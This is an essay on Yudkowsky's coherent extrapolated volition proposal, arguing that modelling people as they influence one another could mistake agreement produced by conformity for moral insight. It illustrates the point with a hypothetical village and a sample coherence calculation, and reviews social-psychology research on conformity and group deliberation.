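# Conformity and false consensus in coherent extrapolated volition

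## Why people are extrapolated together, and the objection this invites

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal that a superintelligent AI should predict what all living people would want if they knew more and had thought harder, and act where those wishes agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an alternative to giving an AI a fixed list of moral rules. Any such list leaves out most of what people care about, and its writers may be wrong in ways that only their descendants would notice.

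In part of the proposal, the AI models people as they influence one another. This influence sometimes leads people to agree because they have learned something, and sometimes because they want to fit in. The objection is that CEV might treat agreement that comes from wanting to fit in as if it came from learning.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains the word "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

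That is a very small step away from the real Fred. Yudkowsky then turns Fred into a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer. He would have to settle moral questions he has never faced, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he became. Depending on how his education went, he could also end up wanting different things. The AI needs a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, to get from the present Fred to an improved one. The programmers write the first of these, called the initial dynamic.

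Yudkowsky offers three measures of what can go wrong along the way. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

- **Spread** is how unpredictable an extrapolated volition is across the ways the extrapolation could go. If Fred might or might not want a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute, his volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is how far an extrapolated volition contradicts itself. Fred is muddled if he would refuse a banana on being given one and complain on not being given one.
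- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the present person. At short distance Fred would agree as soon as someone explained. At medium distance he would need long education and argument first. At long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

### The 2004 formula

Yudkowsky condenses the proposal into a sentence he calls poetic. Its first four phrases describe how the AI should imagine people being improved. "Knew more" covers the case of the boxes. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would prefer a simpler one after another week's thought.

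"Were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. A less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

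The fourth phrase, "had grown up farther together", is the one that matters most here, and the next part takes it up.

According to the rest of the sentence, the AI should act on the improved wishes where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where the wishes "cohere rather than interfere". Where humanity's course is still unpredictable, it should keep options open. Wishes cohere when many extrapolated volitions are clear and predictable, agree strongly, and do not meet strong disagreement, so the strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it. Under the last two phrases, a desire counts only if the person would want it to count, and the whole procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

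### Growing up together

An AI could apply the first three improvements to one person at a time. It would give its model of Fred more knowledge, let the model think, reduce the hatred that Fred disowns, and record the result. This is individual extrapolation, which models each person's improvement without influence from the other people being improved. Joint extrapolation models people's improvement together, including their influence on one another. Yudkowsky asks for joint extrapolation. He pictures an attempt to extrapolate "individual minds and their social interaction", but adds that this picture defines the target and that the AI's actual calculation could be much rougher.

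The distinction concerns how the AI predicts wishes. It is independent of another question Yudkowsky discusses, whether the AI should grant each person's own wish or act only on the wishes people share. An AI could model how people influence one another and then serve each person separately, or it could model each person in isolation and pool the results.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for modelling people together. The first is accuracy. People predictably talk, argue and live with others, and their opinions depend on it, so a model of someone making every decision alone "in a padded cell" would not describe anyone's real future. The second is moral, because he wants the extrapolation to capture the social forces that make people nicer. He returns to these forces when he considers the possibility that only a few people wish to be better than they are, and notes that ideas spread by social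 contact would also enter the extrapolation, "if we want them to". He also answers the objection that nobody can predict how a society will develop. He thinks a single person is no easier to predict, and that in both cases the AI should claim only what it can foresee and calculate the spread of possible outcomes for the rest.

These reasons, accuracy and niceness, support somewhat different models. An accurate model would include all the influence people would really have on one another, including flattery, intimidation and fashion as well as good advice, while a model meant to make people nicer would include only some of it. Yudkowsky allows the AI to leave out some social influences, such as trashy television, if people would not want them included. But the AI models people together by default, and their influence on one another has effects besides making them kinder.

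### The objection

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Joint extrapolation includes the influence that people have on one another.
2. Such influence can bring people to agree without giving any of them a better reason for the view they come to share.
3. The coherence requirement looks for agreement among extrapolated people.
4. The requirement may therefore accept agreement that shows no insight.

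The first and third premises come from Yudkowsky's text. The second is a claim about human beings and depends on the evidence about conformity. Influence often spreads knowledge, as when a friend points out a mistake or a stranger describes a life one had never imagined. People converge from insight when each responds to facts or reasons that support a view, and from conformity when they agree because others hold the view, whatever the reasons for it. The conclusion is modest, since the objection needs only the possibility that extrapolation fails to exclude convergence from conformity.

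In a hypothetical village, people disagree about whether a widow may keep her husband's land. In one version, they learn that widows who lost their land went hungry, and that those who kept it farmed it as well as anyone. They hear this at different times and from different people, and some go and look for themselves. One after another, they give up the custom of taking widows' land, each because of what happened to the widows.

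In the other version, nobody learns anything about widows. The family that owns the mill has always held that widows should keep their land, and people who need the mill stop arguing about it. Their children grow up hearing one opinion and come to hold it sincerely. After thirty years, both villages are unanimous, and people in both hold the view firmly and without contradicting themselves. The second outcome is also easy to predict, because everyone knew what the mill owners thought. Spread and muddle are therefore low in both villages.

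Both villages hold the same view, and it may well be right. The first village's agreement is evidence about how widows ought to live. But if the mill owners had favoured taking the land, the second village would now be just as united behind that, so its agreement is mainly evidence of what the mill owners favour.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims for CEV is to capture moral growth, so that an AI could act today on the horror that people would later feel at some practice they now think normal, as many once thought slavery normal. A future consensus can serve that aim only if people reached it by seeing something that we have missed. If they merely conformed, it is hard to see why anyone now should defer to them. A defender of CEV could reply that conformity doesn't matter, because CEV is meant to find out what humanity would want, and a wish picked up from one's neighbours is still a wish; most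 people acquired most of their values that way. This is a strong reply if agreement only has to establish that people share a wish, but it does not show that a consensus reached through conformity would reflect moral growth.

Yudkowsky did not propose to create agreement through social pressure. He expects disagreements to shrink because some rest on factual mistakes and some on poor reasoning, because some impulses would matter less in the people we wish we were, and because we would not want some of our decisions to count. He does not include growing up together among these reasons but justifies it on other grounds, and he insists that the procedure must not force volitions to cohere. However, even if the AI does not force agreement, the people it models may still put pressure on one another.

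### Neighbouring criticisms and CEV's present standing

Nobody appears to have published this objection to CEV as such. It concerns what people's agreement would be worth if the AI found it, whereas the usual complaint is nearly the opposite, that people would agree on too little. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a wiki article on the forum where much of the discussion has taken place, lists among the main problems the possibility that human values will not converge. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, holds that extrapolating people's preferences "will only diverge", and would look instead for arrangements under which people can live and let live.

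The most similar objection appears in *Troubles with CEV Part2*, a LessWrong post about difficulties with the proposal. The post imagines extrapolating three Catholics, a Muslim and two atheists, and suggests that the AI might make them appear to agree by changing what the word "god" means. That would also be false coherence, but the fault would lie in how the AI interprets people. A commenter replied that forcing one meaning on everybody would make nonsense of what some of them say elsewhere. In the terms used here, the false agreement would show up as muddle. Conformity might not produce muddle, because the person really has changed their mind and their other opinions may have shifted to match.

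A different worry, which Althaus raises in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, is that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might persist even if people had a long time to think before acting. This worry is about what such people would still want, so it would hold even if each of them reflected alone, though fanatics may also put pressure on others.

Recent writers mostly treat CEV as a well-known proposal to move away from. Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, describes it as the long-standing proposal for defining human values and offers a replacement. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) shares CEV's caution about uncertain goals but argues that the framing is not very useful. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, follow Yudkowsky in replacing people's actual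 preferences with an idealized target, but object that CEV is "volitional all the way down". They argue that its only test of correctness is what humanity would want, and that nobody can apply this test without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

### A later version without social growth

Yudkowsky gave a later account of CEV in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The article presents CEV as too complicated for the first advanced AI that anyone builds. Growing up together is no longer among the core directions of extrapolation for an individual, which are having more knowledge, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some gain in self-control.

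It also does not return when the article distinguishes improvement from mere change. An AI needs some standard for which changes count as progress. Simply predicting what civilization will think in a thousand years would not be enough, because by then people might have damaged their own minds while trying to alter them. The article's examples of progress are changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself. Coming to share one's neighbours' views would not qualify under any of the three.

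If the AI extrapolates each person separately and only in these directions, the first premise fails, because the improved people never meet and so cannot pressure or copy one another. Their agreement would then be much better evidence of insight, and the objection would apply to the 2004 formula but not to its successor.

Yudkowsky may not have meant to make that change. The three directions describe extrapolation "on an individual level", so the list might omit social growth only because it falls outside that scope, and he does not withdraw the earlier phrase anywhere in the article. The LessWrong article, last edited in April 2026, still includes "grown up farther together" in the formula.

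Individual extrapolation would not remove all social influence either, because arguments usually come from somebody. Arbital illustrates the second direction with a person who wants revenge on the Capulets but might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. If the AI models that talk, it has to separate the force of the argument from the charm or standing of whoever makes it.

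People also arrive at the extrapolation with opinions they got from their families and neighbours. Better self-knowledge might correct some of these. Another of the article's examples is a campaigner against green shoes who believes the cause is kind, and who would reconsider on seeing how much bitterness was behind it. Someone who saw that they had adopted a view only to please their parents might also reconsider, or might keep the view if they had since come to believe it.

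Leaving out social growth also gives up what Yudkowsky wanted from it in 2004. The AI would be back to consulting people who had grown up in isolation, however well informed, and the result would lack any kindness that people learn only from living with others. A defender who wants to keep that kindness has to let people influence one another again, and then needs some way to tell what that influence has done.

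## What the coherence requirement measures

An AI running CEV may act on a wish only if the wish is coherent. Yudkowsky asks for agreement that is strong, clear and predictable, and that does not meet strong disagreement. He does not promise that people will reach such agreement. If the 2004 proposal can tell the two villages apart, it most likely does so through this requirement, because the AI uses it to decide whether people agree.

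### How support and opposition count

Coherence rises as more people actively agree and falls as more people actively disagree. It also rises as supporters hold their wish more strongly, whether through stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Muddled objectors, who contradict themselves, count for less than objectors whose views are consistent. People who don't care either way don't count toward either side.

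The result can therefore differ from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Arbital applies the same idea to cruelty to animals. Most people would gain little from it in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it.

Yudkowsky also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so opposition counts for more than an equal amount of support, though he doesn't say how much more. He wants the AI to be cautious about approving an action and to respond readily to objections. This makes sense for a powerful AI with uncertain predictions, because a wrong intervention may be hard to undo, whereas people can usually still act for themselves if the AI wrongly holds back.

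The more possible futures an action would rule out, the more agreement the AI needs before taking it. The AI can prevent a future in which somebody releases a plague on modest agreement, because almost every other future stays open. It needs a great deal of agreement to steer everyone into one particular way of life, because that closes off almost everything else.

Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a wish, and they weaken positive wishes ("do this") faster than negative ones ("don't do that"). Yudkowsky imagines that our very distant future selves have an 80% probability of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If muddle and spread grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely,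 rather than guess.

### What the inputs leave out

The number of people on each side, the strength of their feelings and the consistency of their views all describe people at the end of the extrapolation, not how they got there. A person's philosophy may be settled because they thought it through carefully or because they never heard anyone question it. Spread concerns how many ways the extrapolation could have gone, so it can sometimes reveal copying, when a different start would have led the copiers to a different view, but it is low in both villages.

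Distance comes closest to recording how people reached a view. It covers how hard a result would be to explain and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. An AI might struggle to explain a view that people reached by conforming, since it would have no new fact or argument to offer their present selves. But a view that rests on years of study is also hard to explain, and greater distance makes the AI more cautious about both. The firmness of the steps is no better at identifying conformity if a firm step is one that the AI can predict with confidence, because the AI may be able to predict very safely that the miller's customers will come to share the miller's opinion.

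In some versions of the proposal, the AI might not know who had persuaded whom, because Yudkowsky allows it to work with a statistical picture of humanity instead of detailed individuals. For example, it could be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, without knowing how they came to agree.

Kazeev and Phan argue more broadly that even coherent and locally accepted preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. They point out that people in corrupt societies often see bribery as an ordinary way of getting things done. Such a view can be common, sincere and free of contradiction. Kazeev and Phan would judge an AI by standards outside people's preferences, such as how accurate its forecasts are. The coherence requirement has no such standard for checking an agreement.

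### A worked example

Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so the one here is only an illustration. Take a hundred people and a proposed rule. Multiply the number of supporters by the strength of their support, on a scale from 0 to 1, and do the same for the opponents. Then count opposition double, to reflect its greater weight:

score = support − 2 × opposition

When the AI extrapolates people individually, 60 favour the rule and 40 oppose it, all at strength 0.5. Support is 30 and opposition is 20, so the score is 30 − (2 × 20) = −10, and the AI leaves the matter alone. When it extrapolates them jointly, 95 favour the rule at strength 0.8 and 5 oppose it at strength 0.5. Support is 76 and opposition is 2.5, so the score is 76 − (2 × 2.5) = 71.

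The score is 71 regardless of why people changed their minds. Thirty-five opponents may have changed theirs because they met people the rule had helped, or because they grew tired of being in the minority. The AI would need to know the reason to tell insight from conformity, and the calculation does not include it.

Conformity can also raise the score without persuading anyone to support the rule. The table starts from the individual result and changes one or two things at a time.

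| Change from the individual result | Support | Opposition, doubled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 11 opponents stop caring | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| All 40 opponents become muddled, which halves their weight | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 35 opponents change sides, at the same strength of feeling | 47.5 | 5 | 42.5 |
| 35 opponents change sides, and all supporters now feel at strength 0.8 | 76 | 5 | 71 |

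The second row requires only that a few people lose interest in a fight they seem to be losing. In the third row, all forty still object, but living among people who disagree with them has made them ambivalent. They resent the rule but would also feel ashamed to see it fail. Muddled opposition counts for less, so the score turns positive before they have fully given in. If they later give in completely, their muddle disappears and they become clear supporters.

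The last 28.5 points come from stronger feeling. People may come to care more about the rule because they have seen more of its effects, or because everyone around them is enthusiastic. Yudkowsky counts strong emotion as support whatever its cause.

The extra weight on opposition works as a safeguard in the first row. With equal weights, the score would have been 30 − 20 = 10, and a divided population would have seemed mildly in favour. But the safeguard depends on people still objecting when the extrapolation ends. Each opponent who changes sides at strength 0.5 adds 0.5 to support and takes 1 off the doubled opposition, so two thirds of the gain comes from losing an objector. Giving opposition more weight therefore makes the score rise more when social pressure removes an objection.

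It would be good for some dissent to disappear. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's point about bargaining procedures in which each person's fallback is a small chance of becoming dictator. If 1% of people sincerely wanted everyone else to suffer, they could demand almost anything in return for not doing harm. Growing up with others might make such people kinder, and a higher score would then reflect a real improvement. But the score would rise in the same way if growing up with others made people give up justified objections.

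### Searching for a procedure that finds agreement

Yudkowsky does not let the AI force volitions to cohere, so it may find that humanity wants nothing in common. Computing something else to get an answer would defeat the purpose.

Yudkowsky expects some coherence anyway. He expects better information and clearer thinking to settle some disputes, and he expects goodwill to add up in a way that hatred does not. When Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, their wishes cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King each loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other, like the photons in a laser.

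An AI could find all of this by extrapolating each person separately. Gandhi's wishes and King's would add up even if they never influenced each other. Conversation might help people learn faster or bring them arguments they would not have thought of alone. But if most of the agreement appears only when the AI lets people influence one another, corrected facts and goodwill probably don't explain all of it.

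If people's wishes don't cohere, Yudkowsky thinks it acceptable, though dangerous, to try more than one plausible definition of what humanity "wants" and keep one that produces a coherent answer. In his sample rule, the AI extrapolates far enough that people's medium-distance wishes agree, provided that more distant selves don't veto them. If that fails, it tries a different order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it gives up. The rule varies only how far the AI extrapolates and which of the two orders it uses.

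When the AI extrapolates people jointly, extrapolating farther gives them longer to influence one another. Continuing the illustration, suppose the AI needs a score of 50 before it acts. After ten years of growing up together, 75 people favour the rule at strength 0.6 and 25 oppose it at 0.5, for a score of 45 − 25 = 20. After thirty years the score is 71. The search rejects ten years and accepts thirty, and it would do the same if the score had risen because people spent the extra twenty years learning.

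A search that selects for agreement also selects for whatever produces agreement. So it tends to pick procedures with more social influence where influence brings people together, even if nobody intends this. Where contact drives people apart, it would tend to pick procedures with less contact.

Yudkowsky puts five limits on the search. It must look only for coherence, search a small space, and settle for a good enough result instead of the best one. The procedure it finds must not force coherence where none exists. A Last Judge, who can only approve or veto the predicted outcome, must check that the answer makes sense.

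A search for the highest possible coherence might end with a society in which nobody dares to differ. Starting with short extrapolations and stopping at the first good enough result avoids that extreme, but the first result to pass could still be one that people reached by conforming.

Keeping the search small also helps, but only partly. In a related passage about fallback plans, Yudkowsky would let programmers make about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). By that measure, a choice between two procedures gives one bit of influence, which is enough to distort the result if one procedure involves a lot of social pressure and the other very little.

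If programmers may look only for coherence, they can't keep searching until they find an outcome they personally like. But they also can't add a condition about how the coherence arose, so they can't exclude coherence produced by conformity.

Whether agreement produced by conformity counts as coherence then depends mostly on the ban on forcing coherence where none exists. An AI would plainly break this ban if it edited its model of Fred until he agreed with Steve. Correctly predicting that Fred would give in to Steve would not break it, at least on the ordinary meaning of "force", because the pressure comes from Steve. A stricter reading would exclude any agreement that did not exist before people influenced one another, but it would also exclude a great deal of learning, since people often learn from each other.

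According to a warning on Arbital, if a project needed a dozen tries at defining CEV, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Agreement through conformity would be well hidden, because the AI would report a strong and consistent wish that almost everybody shared.

### The opposite worry

Extrapolation might instead make people disagree more. In the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, Stuart Armstrong asks what one could learn about a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a total utilitarian and an extreme libertarian from their ideologies alone. Their ideologies reveal little about whether they are rude or kind from day to day, more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe. The universe one of them would consider paradise would usually be hell to another. People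 are most alike in everyday matters, so Armstrong concludes that coherence gets harder to find as extrapolation goes farther.

He thinks that growing up together is meant to bring these diverging ideals together but only obscures how difficult that is. He proposes reversing the order by finding humanity's coherent volition first and then extrapolating it.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought on whether future people will come to share a correct view of what is good, supports both sides of this dispute. Like Yudkowsky, Forethought holds that much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But the essay also argues that people agree now partly because they have reflected so little, just as two people who start at the same spot are still close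 together after each walks 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. People with different values can also all want health and wealth now, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, they may find that they wanted them for incompatible ends.

According to Forethought, present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. People who express unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade, and the pressure to conform outwardly often changes what they eventually believe. Globalization may have brought moral views closer together by giving countries more reason to conform. This counts against Armstrong's remedy, at least as a cure for false agreement, because an AI that looked for coherence first would start from agreement that already contains a good deal of conformity.

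*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* goes further and denies that people's ethics rest on a shared human core. If that is right, there is no common ground for people to return to by thinking harder.

Commenters on Armstrong's post came close to the objection about conformity but didn't apply it to CEV. One said that social reality gives "convergence for cheap". Another replied that it makes people behave alike quickly and with easy enforcement, but that their values converge much more slowly and with less control. An extrapolation that covers decades would give values time to converge. A third commenter expected people to converge by compromising, as they have increasingly done in the past. Compromise differs from conformity because people who compromise can keep their own views and still agree on what to do, but the coherence requirement might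 not distinguish the two either.

Armstrong's worry strengthens the objection about conformity, even though the worry predicts too little agreement and the objection too much. If people who reflect alone tend to move apart, and the AI nevertheless finds that people who grow up together agree about how to redesign the world, then their influence on one another must have produced much of that agreement. Some of that influence could be good argument, but the less agreement one expects from separate reflection, the more one should wonder what produced the rest.

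The two failures would also have different consequences, because an AI that follows the proposal acts if people conform but does little if they diverge. Doing little is disappointing but fairly safe, since it leaves people's options open.

### When coherence became optional

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the coherence rules within two days of writing them, and left both versions in the paper. He had confused two uses of CEV. One is as an initial dynamic, which determines what system people would want and is then replaced by it. The other is as a lasting arrangement to live under, which he calls a Nice Place to Live. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged to the lasting arrangement, and might appear in the initial dynamic only if they did not make that dynamic too hard to change.

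His reason was that strict rules would protect the programmers' first attempt. If replacing the initial dynamic took near-unanimity, people might never escape its mistakes. He compared this to a rule requiring compromise, which is almost impossible to abolish if abolishing it also requires compromise. A sufficiently strong win should therefore be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

Dropping the original rules removes part of the objection. If strength of feeling and freedom from muddle no longer affect the outcome, it doesn't matter whether conformity raises them. But the number of people who agree still matters. Yudkowsky suggests that agreement of around 80% might be enough to write the successor, and says that giving wiser people more weight would require a majority of extrapolated volitions to decide how to judge wisdom. In the worked example, support is 60 out of 100 people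 under individual extrapolation and 95 under joint extrapolation, so only joint extrapolation meets an 80% threshold. The dissenters also lose the extra weight that the original rules gave them.

The stakes would also be higher, because people would now be choosing the system that governs all later choices. Yudkowsky guesses that the successor will contain a bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if people change their minds. A majority formed through conformity could make its opinion permanent in the same way. He also considers a split in which 80% of people are selfish and 20% are not, and calls it a real possibility that the 80% would vote to exclude the 20% or to make sure they grew up selfish too. He declines to write a rule against this, because such a rule might exclude something better than he could foresee.

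In Arbital's later account, action again depends on most people predictably wanting the same thing, and a determined minority can block what a majority only mildly wants. For example, five people in a hundred might block a rule that the other ninety-five barely cared about, if the five would still object strongly enough after extrapolation.

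## Social pressure, from public agreement to sincere belief

The coherence requirement would accept the agreement in the mill owners' village because the villagers really have come to share the mill owners' opinion. The objection therefore assumes that pressure can change what people believe, which is harder to show than that it can change what they say.

Social pressure can turn public agreement into sincere belief in four stages. A person notices what most others think, and expects to lose something by disagreeing, such as a friend, a customer or a good name. The person then agrees in public while still disagreeing in private, which psychologists call compliance. Finally, some people come to believe what they have been saying, which is called internalization. There is much better evidence for compliance than for internalization.

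In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two reasons for following a majority. People under normative influence go along to meet others' expectations, while people under informational influence take what others say as evidence about the world. A villager who agrees with the mill owners to keep using the mill is under normative influence, and one who thinks the mill owners know more about widows is under informational influence. The two influences usually occur together. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance because it works by changing beliefs. Normative influence can leave beliefs unchanged.

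### Asch's line experiments

The best-known evidence of compliance comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). In each group, seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one, who answered near the end, were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People matching the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students Asch tested gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some went along nearly every time.

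Nobody threatened these students. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) explains that the accomplices had instructions not to look directly at the student or act surprised at his answers. If a student feared consequences for disagreeing, he had imagined them.

Students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Unanimity mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave correct answers, students made only a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority brought errors down to 9%. But when an ally switched to the majority after six rounds, students then gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally.

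Asch also interviewed the students. Some who gave in had quickly decided that they were wrong and the majority was right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Among those who never gave in, some had come to think that the majority was correct but felt obliged to report what they saw. An AI that could read their minds would find private disagreement behind some of the conforming answers and private agreement behind some of the independent ones. It could not rely on asking them how often they had conformed, because everyone who gave in underestimated this.

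Later researchers have found much the same effect. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) cite an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. In their own experiment in Bern, with five accomplices and 202 usable participants, the error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% when participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

Franzen and Mader also had the accomplices answer five political questions. When the accomplices all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed. When the accomplices all said the opposite, 29% of participants still said that unions should have more power. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap compares the effects of two opposite majorities, each of which may have moved some people, so it does not mean that 38% of people gave up an opinion.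 Participants also answered aloud, and may have given little thought to these questions before. The result shows that a group can change the political opinions people express, but not whether people still hold those opinions after leaving the room.

### When nobody can see the answer

Deutsch and Gerard found that people conform even when their audience can't identify them, which suggests that they don't conform only to please it. They tested 101 students on Asch's line-judging task, against a majority of three. Face to face, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction over 24 rounds in which the majority was wrong. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights showed them what the others had supposedly chosen. They still averaged 5.92 errors, far more than people make alone.

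Most of the influence therefore persisted without a visible audience. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to students taking the others' answers as evidence about the lines. Anonymity may have a larger effect than these figures show, because many students had not realized that the others couldn't identify their answers.

In another anonymous version, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to members of the five most accurate of twenty groups. Errors rose to 12.47, although every error hurt the group's chances. Seven of the fifteen students in this condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, so people can conform out of loyalty as well as fear.

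Students gave in less often if they recorded their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. In the anonymous version, errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90 when they wrote it on an erasable pad that only they would see, and to 1.38 when they signed a sheet for the experimenter. Students who began by judging lines from memory, which is harder, also gave in more often over the whole session than those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that giving in once makes it easier to give in again.

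### Moral judgements before, during and after discussion

CEV is mostly about what people value, not matters of fact such as the length of a line. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) studied how groups judge moral dilemmas. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the experiments in full. In one dilemma, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, but suppresses it to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Participants rated how acceptable such choices were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). A high rating counted as utilitarian because it put the greater total benefit ahead of a moral rule.

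In the first experiment, 73 people in groups of four or five rated 16 dilemmas privately. Each group then discussed eight of them for up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private. These final ratings make it possible to distinguish what people agreed to in the group from what they believed afterwards.

The researchers compared several explanations, which predict different patterns.

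| Explanation | Group's rating | Later private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People want to appear principled | Less utilitarian | Unchanged |
| Discussion improves their reasoning | More utilitarian | More utilitarian too |
| Company makes breaking a rule less stressful | More utilitarian | Unchanged |
| People conform to be accepted | Follows the initial majority | Unchanged |
| People take others' views as evidence | Follows the initial majority | Move towards the group's rating |

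Groups gave more utilitarian ratings than their members had given alone, and their ratings followed the initial majority. Afterwards, the members' private ratings were no different from before. This counts against two explanations for the shift, that people wanted to appear principled and that they reasoned better in groups. It fits a combination of lower stress and conformity for the sake of acceptance. Keshmirian concludes that people consented to group judgements they did not necessarily believe in.

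The second experiment, with 70 people meeting by video, had less clear results. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 in private afterwards. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment can't show whether people kept part of the change or returned to their original views. Participants were less anxious after the group stage than before it, as the stress explanation predicts. But they were even less anxious after the final private stage, so by that explanation their final ratings should have been at least as utilitarian as the group's. Keshmirian does not explain this. The experiments also could not show whether group members had briefly agreed or had only compromised.

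Nor do groups always move in this direction. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (2022), the share of utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% when people answered intuitively to 43.7% after they deliberated and 37.0% after group discussion. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* (2024) found that adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups, while adolescents chose similarly in both settings. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* did find groups more sensitive to consequences but no less concerned about moral rules, which casts doubt on the idea that company makes rule-breaking easier. (A later study, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, looks for the same effect in groups of language models.)

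The objection to CEV doesn't depend on which way groups move. But it gets little support from the only one of these studies that clearly shows people returning to their private opinions, because their agreement seems to have lasted no longer than the meeting.

### Hidden opinions and stronger ones

A three-minute discussion among strangers is a poor model of social pressure from neighbours over a lifetime. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes what can happen over longer periods. He calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. If enough people do this, each of them sees a consensus that few may believe in, and keeps quiet because of it.

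People who hide an opinion usually hide their reasons for it too. Kuran argues that public discussion then loses facts and arguments that many people know. The next generation may never hear them and may sincerely adopt the public view. In the mill owners' village, the parents could have privately disagreed all their lives while their children grew up hearing only one side. Pressure would not have to change anyone's mind, because the children would start with the opinion their parents had only pretended to hold.

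One problem with open discussion is that the members of a group can end up with a more extreme version of the view they already leaned towards. The legal scholar Sunstein (2000) describes this effect, called group polarization, in *Deliberative Trouble?*. People who cautiously favour gun control, for example, will probably favour it enthusiastically after talking to one another. Sunstein gives two main causes. People adjust to the group to protect their reputation and self-image, and they hear a limited set of arguments, most of which support the side the group already favours.

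Polarization could lower or raise coherence in CEV. If people mostly talk to those who agree with them, each camp becomes more extreme and humanity's wishes cohere less. But if most people already lean the same way on a question, talking could turn a mild preference into a strong one and raise coherence. Their private views could shift too. According to Sunstein, people also tend to shift when researchers poll them anonymously after the discussion. The shift may partly reflect good arguments, though a one-sided selection of good arguments can still mislead.

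The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberative polls, in which diverse groups discuss public issues with the help of prepared materials. Sunstein reports that these groups do not polarize, at least not systematically, and he credits the setting, because the materials present competing claims of fact and value. But he also notes that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members, so mixing is not a complete remedy. In the village, widows might attend every meeting and still be largely ignored.

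Whether joint extrapolation would make people more extreme therefore depends on which conversations the AI includes in its model. A realistic model would include many conversations among like-minded people. A model based on Fishkin's polls would be less likely to produce polarization, but it would also be further from how people grow up together.

### The reply that CEV reads private volitions

A defender of CEV can reasonably answer much of this evidence by pointing out that CEV does not count public statements. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works from a readout of a person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. It could disregard a villager's praise for the mill owners, just as it disregards Fred's excuse for wanting Steve dead. If a student saw which line was right but named the wrong one, the AI would go by what the student saw.

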